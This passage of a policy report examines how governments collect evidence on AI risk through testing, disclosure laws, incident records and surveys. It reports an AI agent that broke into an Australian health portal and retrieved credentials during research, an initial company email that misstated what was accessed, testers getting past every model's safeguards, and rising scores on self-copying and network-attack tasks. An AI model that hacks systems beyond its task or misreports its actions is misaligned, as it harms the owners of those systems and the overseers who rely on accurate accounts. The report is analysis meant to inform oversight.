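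Evidence collected by governments also has gaps, because each institute studies what its government tells it to. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that South Korea's institute covers the risk of people losing control of AI systems, while the US centre, CAISI, focuses mainly on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A minister who relied on CAISI alone might learn little about loss of control and wrongly assume the risk is small.

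Skew is therefore a good reason to add government evidence to what companies and academics produce, since the government's errors will be partly different, but it gives little reason to trust government evidence more. All three groups could be wrong in the same way on questions that are hard for anyone to measure.

### Why those who know don't share

Suppose that a study of how fraudsters use a chatbot would cost its developer £2 million. The developer would save £500,000 by dealing with fewer complaints, while banks and their customers would save £20 million. The developer won't run the study, even though the total savings would be about ten times the cost. If the developer already had the results, publishing them might lead to lawsuits and would help its competitors.

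Casper and colleagues add that a company may prefer not to put risks in writing. They quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email to a supervisor about a possible design fault may later implicate the company in court. They also cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a case in which a company's internal communications about risk counted against it. A developer therefore has a legal reason to avoid documenting dangers, and perhaps to avoid looking for them.

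Their remedy is a set of 15 goals for evidence-seeking policy. Governments would set up institutes to study AI, and developers would have to:

- register their most advanced systems, including any they don't plan to release;
- assess the risks themselves and have an independent third party do so too;
- monitor and report on how people use released systems;
- document their security, computing resources and shutdown procedures;
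- report serious incidents promptly.

Officials would see the full documents, and the public would see redacted versions. Courts could compare a company's documents with those of its competitors, which would give the company a reason to do the work properly. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues judged that the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 goals and that the United Kingdom had adopted only one, by creating UK AISI.

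Private parties can get some information from AI developers without a legal requirement. A bank can refuse to buy a model until it sees the test results, and an insurer can refuse to cover the developer. Companies also volunteer information, as Anthropic did when it let METR examine its internal data. But Anthropic decided what the public could see afterwards, and a less willing company could have refused altogether. Customers and insurers can bargain only for what matters to them, which may not include harm to strangers. Of these tools, only a legal duty to disclose works on a developer with nothing to gain from openness.

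Even a legal duty to report may not produce the information. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that the EU's duty to report incidents has important limits, and that regulators should interpret it in light of its purpose so that cases like the Hugging Face break-in are reported. It illustrates the danger with two other incidents from 2026, one involving RubyGems in May and the other a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. Governments also have less power over companies based abroad, which is a problem for nearly every country except the United States.

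Whittlestone and Clark asked for much less. They imagined governments testing what an ordinary customer could buy and tracking published research, and they said in a footnote that they were not seeking privileged access to companies' internal information. Security was partly an exception, since companies might share confidential information about threats. This was a reasonable plan for face recognition products in 2021, but it would reveal little about an unreleased model or about how much AI is speeding up a developer's own research. Governments now need legal powers to get that information from developers.

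### What officials gain by doing the work

Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, wrote the paper with Jack Clark of Anthropic, a company that governments would monitor under their proposal. They accept that outsiders can do some of the measuring but give three reasons for governments to do part of it themselves.

When a government collects evidence itself, its officials can choose the questions and work alongside the people measuring, which makes the results more likely to be usable in a decision. The work also trains public servants who understand the technology and can advise other departments. Finally, a government that owns its datasets and tools can reuse them for new questions and depends less on others.

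An example from Whittlestone and Clark shows why relying on companies for evidence is a problem. From 2015 to 2017, Amazon ran an annual contest in which robots picked items and stowed them on shelves. It gave the public a regular measure of progress in a field where comparisons are difficult. Amazon then ended the contest because, as they understood it, the company was disappointed with the progress. That may have been a sensible business decision, but evidence of slow progress is also useful to a government planning for the effects of automation on jobs.

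They recommend a hybrid in which government sets the objectives and keeps the core data and tools, while universities and companies do some of the work under contracts or grants. It would begin with small pilot projects, such as a national record of harm caused by AI systems.

The obvious objection is that governments are bad at collecting evidence. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan themselves describe a US government hampered by accumulated veto points and excessive procedure. A department could spend two years designing a test for a model that people stop using after one year.

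In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should start early, because recruiting experts and setting up secure ways to test models and share information takes years, so a government that waits for an obvious danger will be too late. This is persuasive, but they also say that governments should spend almost without limit on being prepared, because even a 5 per cent chance that a measure helps would justify its cost many times over. Here they overlook the shortage of good testers, who can't work on two projects at once, and the fact that information has no value if it wouldn't change anyone's decision.

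The hybrid is the better answer to the objection. A government can pay someone else to run an eight-week laboratory trial, but it needs a few skilled staff of its own to ask a sensible question, notice a bad test and understand the result. Without them, it would have to trust whoever it hired.

### How the 2021 predictions turned out

Whittlestone and Clark predicted three things that would happen if governments did not take their advice. Governments have since taken some of it by setting up bodies such as UK AISI and CAISI, so later events are not a clean test of the predictions.

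Whittlestone and Clark predicted that companies would take advantage of the lack of monitoring to release AI that harmed other people, and that governments would lack the tools to respond. The growth of AI-assisted fraud partly fits this prediction, although nobody knows how much of it better monitoring would have prevented. The break-in at Hugging Face fits less well because OpenAI's agents harmed another company during a test, whereas Whittlestone and Clark were thinking mainly of products on the market.

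They also expected the gap between what companies and governments know to widen, so that unpleasant surprises would lead to hurried and imprecise laws. The gap is large, but the prediction about laws has held up less clearly. One possible example of imprecise drafting is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have placed requirements on AI models costing more than $100 million to train. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, and Winter and Bullock report that the final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. But SB 1047 never became law. In Washington the problem has been inaction. In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan still found no concrete federal action, even on measures that people with opposing views of AI support.

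Finally, Whittlestone and Clark predicted that others would fill the gap, most likely with measurement schemes that companies paid for and that served commercial interests. Anthropic and OpenAI now publish many of the most informative figures about their own research. But METR has criticised one of Anthropic's reports and judged its own measurements of an OpenAI model unreliable, which fits the prediction poorly. Whittlestone and Clark were broadly right about who would hold the information, but they overestimated how much law the surprises would produce.

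### The demand for evidence first

Many people in the debate over SB 1047 wanted evidence before regulation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying that California's approach must be based on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued later that year that governments should keep their existing rules until they understand the marginal risks of AI compared with other computer systems.

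Seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani made a more careful version of the case in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024). They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet a high standard, because significant laws passed without a clear understanding could do more harm than good. They also called for more transparency from developers and better monitoring of harm after release.

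Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is essential, but they object that the seventeen gave regulators no particular role in obtaining it and set milestones too vague for anyone to know when researchers had met them. A government could wait indefinitely for such milestones. One, for example, was a taxonomy of risks, although a large one already existed.

Their main reply depends on the difference between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring companies to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that limited evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, though not always a decisive one. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process regulation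 now, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

This argument has limits. In the earlier invented example, the test was useful to a minister who put the chance of danger at 5 per cent but not to one who put it at 1 per cent. Thin evidence therefore supports a process rule if the rule's results could change a decision and serious advisers disagree about which decision is right, but it doesn't support collecting documents that nobody will use.

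The two kinds of rule can also overlap. If developers need an independent assessment before release and the assessors have a six-month waiting list, the rule is in effect a six-month ban. Some of the 15 goals also go beyond gathering information, such as the one requiring labels on AI-generated content. To tell which kind of rule she has, a minister can ask whether a developer that follows every step and honestly reports a bad result may still release the system. If so, it is a process rule; otherwise, it is at least partly substantive and needs stronger evidence behind it.

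California's later choices fit the asymmetry quite well. After the veto, the state passed SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their policies for handling catastrophic risks. The evidence of catastrophe was still inconclusive, but justifying the new law required much less certainty because it mostly made companies publish documents they were already producing.

### Tobacco, oil and the uses of doubt

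Casper and colleagues suspect that some people who call for evidence want delay. They compare the debate over AI with the debates over tobacco in about 1965 and fossil fuels in about 1985, when companies promoted biased science and insisted that nobody yet knew enough to act. They present three quotations that are hard to tell apart and invite readers to guess which comes from the 2024 letter to Newsom, which from congressional testimony on tobacco in 1965, and which from a 1990 article against climate action.

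They also point out that the 2024 statement did not disclose company affiliations held by five of its seventeen authors. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI companies. The authors later added a note saying that some of them had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. This lack of disclosure was a failing, because readers might judge a call for more evidence before regulation differently if they knew that some of its authors could face the regulation.

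But the resemblance between the quotations is weak evidence about AI. A company facing regulation will ask for more proof whether or not its product is dangerous, so the request is little evidence of danger. People also call evidence inadequate when it really is inadequate. By 1965 doctors had years of studies linking smoking to lung cancer, but there is no comparable body of evidence for an AI-caused catastrophe.

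The lessons people draw from history also depend on which cases they study. Winter and Bullock suggest that excessive regulation of nuclear power kept dirtier fuels in use and probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution. Kapoor and Narayanan note that the US government restricted exports of encryption software and proposed compulsory back doors because it feared that criminals would hide their messages. It later gave up most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. Someone who studied only these cases would conclude that governments should demand more evidence before they act.

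*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses the tobacco and oil cases more cautiously. It recounts how companies misrepresented critical data while governments were deciding what to do, but it says this doesn't mean AI companies have the same motives. It also describes rules that worked, including building codes and rules on seat belts and pesticides.

The tobacco companies could mislead people for so long partly because they held evidence that others could not see. AI developers also hold such evidence, and a government that required them to disclose it would not need to decide whether they were honest. Whether a demand for scientific proof causes delay depends on whether anyone has to look for the proof. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, therefore overstated the point when he wrote, after breaking with the company, that such a demand "is always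 a formula for inaction and delay".

### Where the two sides now agree

In July 2025 the seventeen researchers who wrote the 2024 statement published a fuller set of proposals with three others. They also listed their ties to companies, which they had not done in 2024. The researchers acknowledged that people had sometimes used the language of evidence to justify inaction, citing tobacco and fossil fuels as examples. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, monitor harm afterwards, protect outside researchers from legal threats, and require major developers to disclose more about their safety practices.

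Much of this matches what Casper and colleagues proposed in February. However, the twenty would only offer incentives for testing before release, while Casper and colleagues would make risk assessments compulsory. The twenty also put more weight on marginal risk and on keeping the duties proportionate. But both groups now think governments should help produce evidence, and a minister could adopt most of their shared proposals without deciding which group is right about the size of the danger.

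### The burden on companies

Companies could still object that the paperwork will slow them down. Casper and colleagues reply that reporting is much less burdensome than substantive regulation, and that the largest developers have already promised to do the most demanding parts, such as risk assessments. For example, a rule that the US Commerce Department proposed under President Biden would have required developers of the most advanced systems to report their safety test results and how they protected their models from theft. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months.

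Winter and Bullock add that none of the affected companies objected to the basic idea, though OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the details and stressed that the government must keep the information secure. The department abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order behind it.

Before a company can send the email, someone has to run the tests it describes, which costs money. A company that already runs them will pay little extra, but the government may learn little that the company wasn't going to publish anyway. To produce much new evidence, the rule has to cover companies that don't already test, and they would bear a real cost. That cost could still be well worth bearing. A £1 million test is a small expense for a company that spends hundreds of millions on a model, though not for a start-up with ten employees.

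This makes it important to decide who must report. Casper and colleagues defend thresholds based on computing power or cost, arguing that a mistake would only mean some unnecessary paperwork. That is true if developers only have to file a form, but an independent audit would burden them more. Thresholds can also miss the systems that matter, as DeepSeek's model shows. Winter and Bullock would let a regulator update the definition, which is faster than passing a new law but gives more power to unelected officials.

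A less obvious drawback is that a developer's lawyers will want to edit its risk assessments if courts can read them. Casper and colleagues are right that requiring documentation prevents companies from writing nothing, but it can't make them candid. A government might get franker reports by promising not to use them as proof of fault, although this would weaken the accountability that Casper and colleagues also want.

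### The slippery slope

The other fear is that reporting will gradually lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that this could happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers to go further, and that evidence should inform such decisions. They think it would be strange to protect a democratic society from information about the products it uses.

This is a good answer to anyone who simply wants the public kept in the dark, but it is less convincing about how governments behave. Casper and colleagues spend much of their paper on how people produce and use evidence badly, so they can't assume that officials will read it well. One alarming test result could lead to a bad law. A register of AI models would also make a licensing scheme easier to introduce later, whatever the evidence showed. Winter and Bullock want governments to gather information partly so that they are ready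 to regulate, and they concede that rules are hard to change once in place. Companies are therefore right to see a connection between reporting and regulation.

Kapoor and Narayanan also worry about a slippery slope, but they think it starts later, with limits on who may have powerful AI. They fear these would lead to licences for each model and bans on open-weight models, and they ask supporters of such limits to say where they would stop. They don't extend this fear to transparency and auditing, which they list among the measures that people with opposing views of AI support. They also judge a government's actions partly by whether those actions bypass the normal democratic process. By that standard, the abandoned Commerce Department rule had a weakness, because it relied on the Defense Production Act, a legal basis some conservatives objected to. A reporting law passed by Congress would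 have avoided this problem.

The evidence could also support lighter rules. The laboratory trial in which chatbots made little difference to novices would have helped a developer arguing against restrictions. To convince companies of this, a government could specify in law what it may use their reports for, require a separate vote before adding any restriction, and let the reporting duty expire after a few years unless the legislature renews it.

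## The means of collecting evidence and what they have yielded

A government that wants its own evidence can test AI models, make developers disclose what they know, record incidents, monitor how people use AI, or help outsiders to investigate. By the end of 2026 governments had tried all five methods, though some of the laws behind them were only months old. They had learned much more about what AI systems can do in tests than about how much harm the systems cause.

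### What government testers have found

UK AISI has tested more than 30 advanced models since November 2023. Developers let its staff query the models directly, sometimes before release or with different safeguards from those the public gets. The staff give the models tasks that a computer can score, put AI agents into simulated computer networks, and try to get past the models' safeguards as an attacker would. They also run trials that compare people using a chatbot with people using only the internet.

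The UK AI Security Institute at first shared its results mainly with government and AI companies. In December 2025 it published a summary, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which describes trends without naming the models.

| What UK AISI measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on cyber tasks suited to someone early in a security career | Under 9% (late 2023) | About 50% (2025) |
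| Success on software tasks that take a human at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Success on simplified steps towards a model copying itself | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% (summer 2025) |
| Expert time needed to defeat a leading model's safeguards on biology | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

Although the last row is good news, testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried. They also found almost no link between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack. Policymakers therefore can't assume that safeguards will improve as models become more capable, and strict protection on one company's model does little good if a rival's equally capable model has none.

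One study is directly relevant to the dispute between her advisers about novices and pathogens. People without a scientific background wrote instructions for a virus experiment, some using a leading model and others using only the internet. Those with the model had 4.7 times the odds of producing workable instructions (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). For example, if 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, about 54 per cent of the model group would have.

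The result looks alarming compared with that of the trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory, where chatbots made no significant difference to how many people finished the work. The two studies used different tasks and models, but their results are consistent if chatbots help people more with writing instructions than with carrying them out. The UK AI Security Institute also reports that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. That is weaker evidence, because keen participants might both ask more questions and work more carefully.

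### Measuring the speed of cyber progress

UK AISI also estimates how quickly models are improving at computer attacks, using the same kind of time horizon as METR. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

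The first revision alone makes a large difference. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. After two years, that task length would reach about two hours if it doubled every eight months, but about nine hours if it doubled every 4.7 months.

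Some of the revision may come from different starting dates. The curve in the December summary starts in early 2023, while the February estimate starts in late 2024. But the newer figure does not depend on any single model, since it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one is left out.

The tests are also nearly too easy to measure the newest models. Only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. UK AISI limits how much text a model may process on each task so that results stay comparable over the years. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a time horizon. The institute therefore knows that the figures measured under the limit understate what the models can do, but it doesn't know by how much.

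Simulated attacks are harder. UK AISI built two practice networks, one copying a company's computers, which takes 32 steps to attack, and one copying an industrial control system, which takes seven. In the December summary, models rarely completed the second or third of nine stages in one such exercise. By May 2026, a new version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack on the company network in six of ten attempts and the attack on the industrial one in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed the company network attack in three of ten.

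Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can do something, but too few to rank the models. Six successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 26 to 88 per cent, and three in ten with a rate from 7 to 65 per cent. The networks were also small and undefended, and the model started with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. The UK AI Security Institute says its results do not show how well these skills would work against defended systems, which is most of what a minister worried about a blackout needs to know.

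Two other results are more useful than the scores. First, an earlier version of Mythos Preview had not completed the industrial network. A rule that required testing only when a company launched a new model would miss an improvement like this one. Second, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, UK AISI's comparison of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, found that models got further the more computing power they could use on an attack, with no sign of levelling off. A tester with a small budget will therefore underestimate what a rich attacker could do with the same model.

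UK AISI has also measured how soon such skills spread beyond companies that can monitor their users. On its cyber tests, a recent open-weight model was four to seven months behind the best models. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Once a closed model shows a dangerous skill, then, the minister may have about half a year before anyone can download a model that has it too.

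It is harder to find a government decision that these findings changed. When the summary came out, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stated that it was not meant to make policy recommendations. The clearest effects have been on companies' decisions. Companies have fixed weaknesses that the testers found before release, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British businesses on their defences. British ministers have no AI law that lets them block a release, so even a frightening test result can't lead them to block one. The same result would be more useful to a government with that power.

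### What developers must disclose

Officials with access to a model can test what it can do, but testing can't show what happened during the model's training or what a company found in its own tests and did not share. Governments have begun to rely on disclosure laws for that information.

| Law | Who reports what | To whom | When | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models: evaluations, risk assessments, security measures, serious incidents | European Commission's AI Office | Documents on request; incidents without undue delay | A summary of the training content; little of the rest |
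| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers: safety policies, reports on new models, risks from internal use, critical safety incidents | The public, and the state's Office of Emergency Services | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; internal risks usually every three months | Policies and model reports; incidents only in anonymised yearly summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers: safety policies and safety incidents | The public, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Incidents within 72 hours | Policies, and a yearly report from the office |

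The American laws specify in advance what a developer must hand over. The EU's rules do too, but they also let officials ask follow-up questions, which is useful when officials don't yet know what they are looking for. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 and used it that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August.

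According to Mondaq, the EU sent companies two sets of requests. One covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of released models, and the Commission didn't name the companies that received it. The other, about transparency and copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The number of companies answering questions about dangerous models may therefore be much smaller than 30. News coverage made the two sets look like one large response to the summer's break-ins. The headline of Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026), for example, has the EU questioning dozens of companies after a series of incidents.

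Each request has to state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers fall short, the AI Office can test the model itself. The Commission is building secure facilities for this, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), and in extreme cases it could restrict a model or have it withdrawn. These powers give a developer reasons to answer properly that it would not have if an academic asked the same question.

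Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a report by Euronews, says the European Commission's AI Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. It is too early to tell whether compelling disclosure produced more, because the Commission was still reviewing replies in October, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

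Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the agents were running in internal company tests, while many of the Act's duties concern models already on the market. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. If she is wrong, the EU's strongest instrument would not cover the period when a new model is least understood. California's law covers that period more directly by requiring developers to provide regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

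A disclosure law cannot make a developer report what it hasn't noticed. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI could have truthfully told any regulator that it knew of no break-in at an Australian government website, although one of its agents had broken into one six weeks earlier.

### What a reporting deadline would have changed

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then hacked into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

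OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. The attack on Hugging Face had led OpenAI to search through billions of old training and test runs. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff saw the email the following afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email.

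| Delay | Length | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's record of it | 54 days | Closer monitoring of agents in training; better alarms on the portal |
| From OpenAI's record to its email | 29 days | A legal deadline for reporting |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days | A staffed contact point and rules for passing reports on |

A deadline of 72 hours from discovery would have brought the email forward almost four weeks, to 15 August. A 15-day deadline would have brought it forward two weeks. Neither would have shortened the longest delay, which came before OpenAI knew of the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion. To find such breaches sooner, a government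 would have to monitor its own computers better and require developers to monitor their agents as they run.

How a law defines a reportable incident can matter more than its reporting deadline. California's SB 53 mainly covers incidents that involve death, injury or catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The Medicare agent took aggregate statistics and internal files, and ministers called the impact relatively minor, so SB 53's 15-day reporting period would probably never have started. Ministers who want to hear about small failures, because they may warn of large ones, have to include them in the definition and accept that most of the reports will be of little interest.

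Early reports will also contain mistakes. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the agent accessed credentials. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces the company's later public statement, which lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved. The correction is serious because anyone who held working credentials might have been able to get back in. The law should therefore require a quick first notice and a fuller report later, without punishing honest errors in the first. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, made a similar point in October, telling an Australian inquiry that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

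OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report such breaches, and acknowledged that reporting was then voluntary. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* describes plans for compulsory reporting and a regulator that can test models and impose penalties, with legislation due in 2027. Companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties, but HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* notes that the deadline for reporting is not yet known.

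One minor breach led to a plan for a new law within two months of becoming public, while two years of British testing mostly produced advice. The breach had more effect because it happened to a government that could respond, and because voters understood it at once. It was not better evidence about AI, since it was a single example of one unreleased model getting into one old portal. A minister should expect incidents to drive policy whether or not they are representative, which is a good reason to have other evidence ready when one occurs.

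### Counting incidents

A government needs a record of AI incidents to learn whether they are becoming more common. The best-known international record is the OECD's AI incidents monitor, which automatically collects news reports and groups those about the same event. It separates incidents, in which an AI system contributed to harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could have. The method is cheap, covers many countries and needs no cooperation from companies.

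But the monitor can count only what journalists write about. The Medicare breach became public in late September, when it drew worldwide coverage. A database of this kind would have shown nothing about it in June, July or August, and a chart by date of publication would show the danger appearing about three months late. A pensioner who loses her savings to a cloned voice may never appear in the data. Press coverage also favours famous companies, new kinds of accident and countries with many reporters. If the number of recorded incidents doubles in a year, the increase could reflect more incidents or more interest from editors.

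Depending on the definition of an incident, a careful clerk could record one, two or even four in Australia. OpenAI's statement describes activity at four agencies. At one, Victoria's health department, OpenAI's agents used an exposed access key to query a reporting system, and the company says it is unclear how much of this should have been accessible. Australia's deputy prime minister had earlier described the contacts with the other three agencies as "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

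Compulsory reports would partly fix this by including events that no journalist heard of, but the count would still depend on how hard each company looked. OpenAI found the Australian breaches by searching its old records, and Kwon said it was extending the search back to November 2025. A company that never searched would have fewer incidents on record and might be more dangerous. Regulators should therefore ask companies to report how many runs they checked, and how thoroughly, alongside every count of incidents. Nobody outside the AI companies can yet compare agent incidents with the number of runs, as aviation authorities can compare accidents with flights.

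For harms such as fraud, police forces and banks would be better sources than newspapers. They already take reports from victims and could easily add a question about whether AI was involved, though many victims wouldn't know the answer.

### Monitoring use

Incidents are a small, visible part of AI use, most of which is ordinary. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish analyses of what people do with their chatbots, based on samples of real conversations, and these give more detail than any survey could. However, the companies choose the categories, and each sees only its own customers. Somebody planning a crime may well prefer an open-weight model to avoid being observed.

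Governments can survey a representative sample of people. The UK AI Security Institute surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters about the 2024 general election. In the week before the vote, 32 per cent of those who used chatbots had used one to research election topics, equivalent to 13 per cent of eligible voters. This shows how many people a misleading chatbot might reach, but not whether it would mislead them. The institute therefore also ran randomised trials, in which chatbots and ordinary internet searches reduced belief in false claims by almost the same amount. Other studies have found otherwise, as the institute acknowledges. Even so, using a survey to measure exposure and a trial to measure the effect is a good model for studying other risks.

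Testers can also look at what people are building. UK AISI classified more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect AI agents to financial services. Older tools mostly let the agent read and analyse data, but new ones increasingly let it carry out transactions, with the sharpest shift between June and July 2025. This gives early notice of a change that a survey of banks might take a year to detect. It is weak evidence of the size of the change, though, because a listed tool may have no users.

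Official business surveys give the best measure of how quickly AI is spreading through an economy, as long as the question stays the same. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they use AI. For two years it asked only about use in producing goods or services. In late 2025 it changed the question to cover any business function, which brought in firms that used a chatbot only for marketing or accounts. The reported share of firms using AI rose within weeks from about 10 per cent to about 17 per cent, and most of the rise came from the new wording. Treating the two sets of figures as one series would therefore greatly overstate how fast adoption grew.

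The new question was probably better, since a firm that does its accounts with AI is using AI. The bureau could have kept the series intact by asking half of the sample the old question and half the new one for a few months, which would have shown how much the wording changed the answers. UK AISI did the opposite in its cyber tests, keeping an old limit it knew was too low so that it could compare models over time. A government monitoring AI will face this choice repeatedly because AI changes faster than most things statisticians count. Running both versions for a while costs more, but an unbroken series is worth the money if a policy depends on the trend.

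None of these sources measures harm. If 17 per cent of firms use AI, that could mean better customer service or thousands of badly checked invoices.

### Paying and protecting other investigators

Some questions need years of work or researchers outside government. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, for example, funds outside research into making AI systems do what people intend. It announced its first grants in February 2026, when its total funding reached £27 million, according to the institute. This kind of research could settle questions that tests of existing models can't, such as whether a training method will still work on a more capable model. But it won't produce results in time to help a minister who has to decide on a model release next month.

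Researchers also need permission. Developers' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, but researchers have to do this to test whether the safeguards work. They may lose their accounts or be threatened with legal action. A safe harbour is a promise, by law or by the company, that neither will happen if they follow agreed rules, such as reporting a flaw privately before publishing it. The promise needs to cover accounts as well as lawsuits, since researchers can't test a model without access to it.

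Criminals could pose as researchers. The rules can deal with most of this by requiring people to register their tests beforehand and by excluding anyone who keeps or sells what they extract. Registration will put off some honest researchers who dislike paperwork, but these rules are better than letting the company decide who may criticise it.

Outside research can lead to action quickly. In October 2026, international security researchers used AI to find vulnerabilities in a popular programming language, and the Australian government took several websites down for urgent repairs, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The researchers were looking for flaws in ordinary software, not in an AI model, but they showed officials what current AI can find, and officials could act on the findings the same week.

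Employees can reveal what a company knows but has left out of its reports. SB 53 forbids large developers from punishing staff who warn the authorities about catastrophic dangers, but it mainly protects those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. An engineer who notices a problem while maintaining the training computers may not be covered. The law also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns. The EU has extended its general whistleblower protection to breaches of the AI Act. This protection covers more kinds of worker but only helps if the conduct breaks the law.

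A government can't build its evidence collection around whistleblowers, because they come forward when they choose, they often know only part of what happened, and some have a grudge. Their main value may be as a deterrent, since a company is less likely to leave a bad result out of its official reports if any of fifty colleagues could safely mention it to a regulator. Governments also need people who can judge whether a warning is right. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, responded to its government's new plans by asking, "Where are those people in the plan?"

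### Matching the instrument to the question

| Instrument | What it can show about size | What it can show about timing |
|---|---|---|
| Government tests | Whether a model can carry out the steps of an attack | How fast the skill is growing, and how far behind open-weight models are |
| Compelled disclosure | What the developer found, and how strong its safeguards are | What unreleased models can do, and how much AI is speeding up research |
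| Incident reports | How much damage real events have caused | Whether small failures are becoming more common, if companies search equally hard |
| Usage data and surveys | How many people or firms are exposed | How fast a technology is spreading |
| Funded trials | How much a model helps real people | Little, because a new model usually arrives before the results |
| Outside researchers and whistleblowers | Dangers that a company missed or kept quiet | Occasional early warning |

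If the minister's advisers disagree only about how long a blackout would last, she needs to know how far an AI agent gets against a network with working defences, and how long engineers would take to restore power afterwards. Another estimate of the doubling time would not help her. UK AISI is adding active defences to its practice networks, which should help show how far an agent gets. Only the electricity companies can find out how long restoring power would take, through exercises that need no AI model.

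If the advisers disagree only about the date, the policymaker should run a modest test often and keep its settings fixed. She should also require developers to tell her when an unreleased model does much better than its predecessor. Even then, the gap of four to seven months between closed and open-weight models is too short to obtain electrical transformers, which take three years to arrive.

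## Whether government evidence can be trusted

Trust in government evidence should depend on the competence, independence and openness of the institute that produces it, and an institute can have one of these qualities but lack another. Suppose a government laboratory reports that a new model gives no useful help to someone trying to make a pathogen. The testers may have lacked the skill to find the danger. They may have found it but toned down the report because the government wants the developer to succeed. Or they may be right but keep their methods secret, so no outside scientist can confirm the result.

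A critic of government-led collection would say that states fail these tests often enough to do harm, because people trust official results more than they should. The critic could cite many examples from the US record in 2026 and some from the British record.

### Competence

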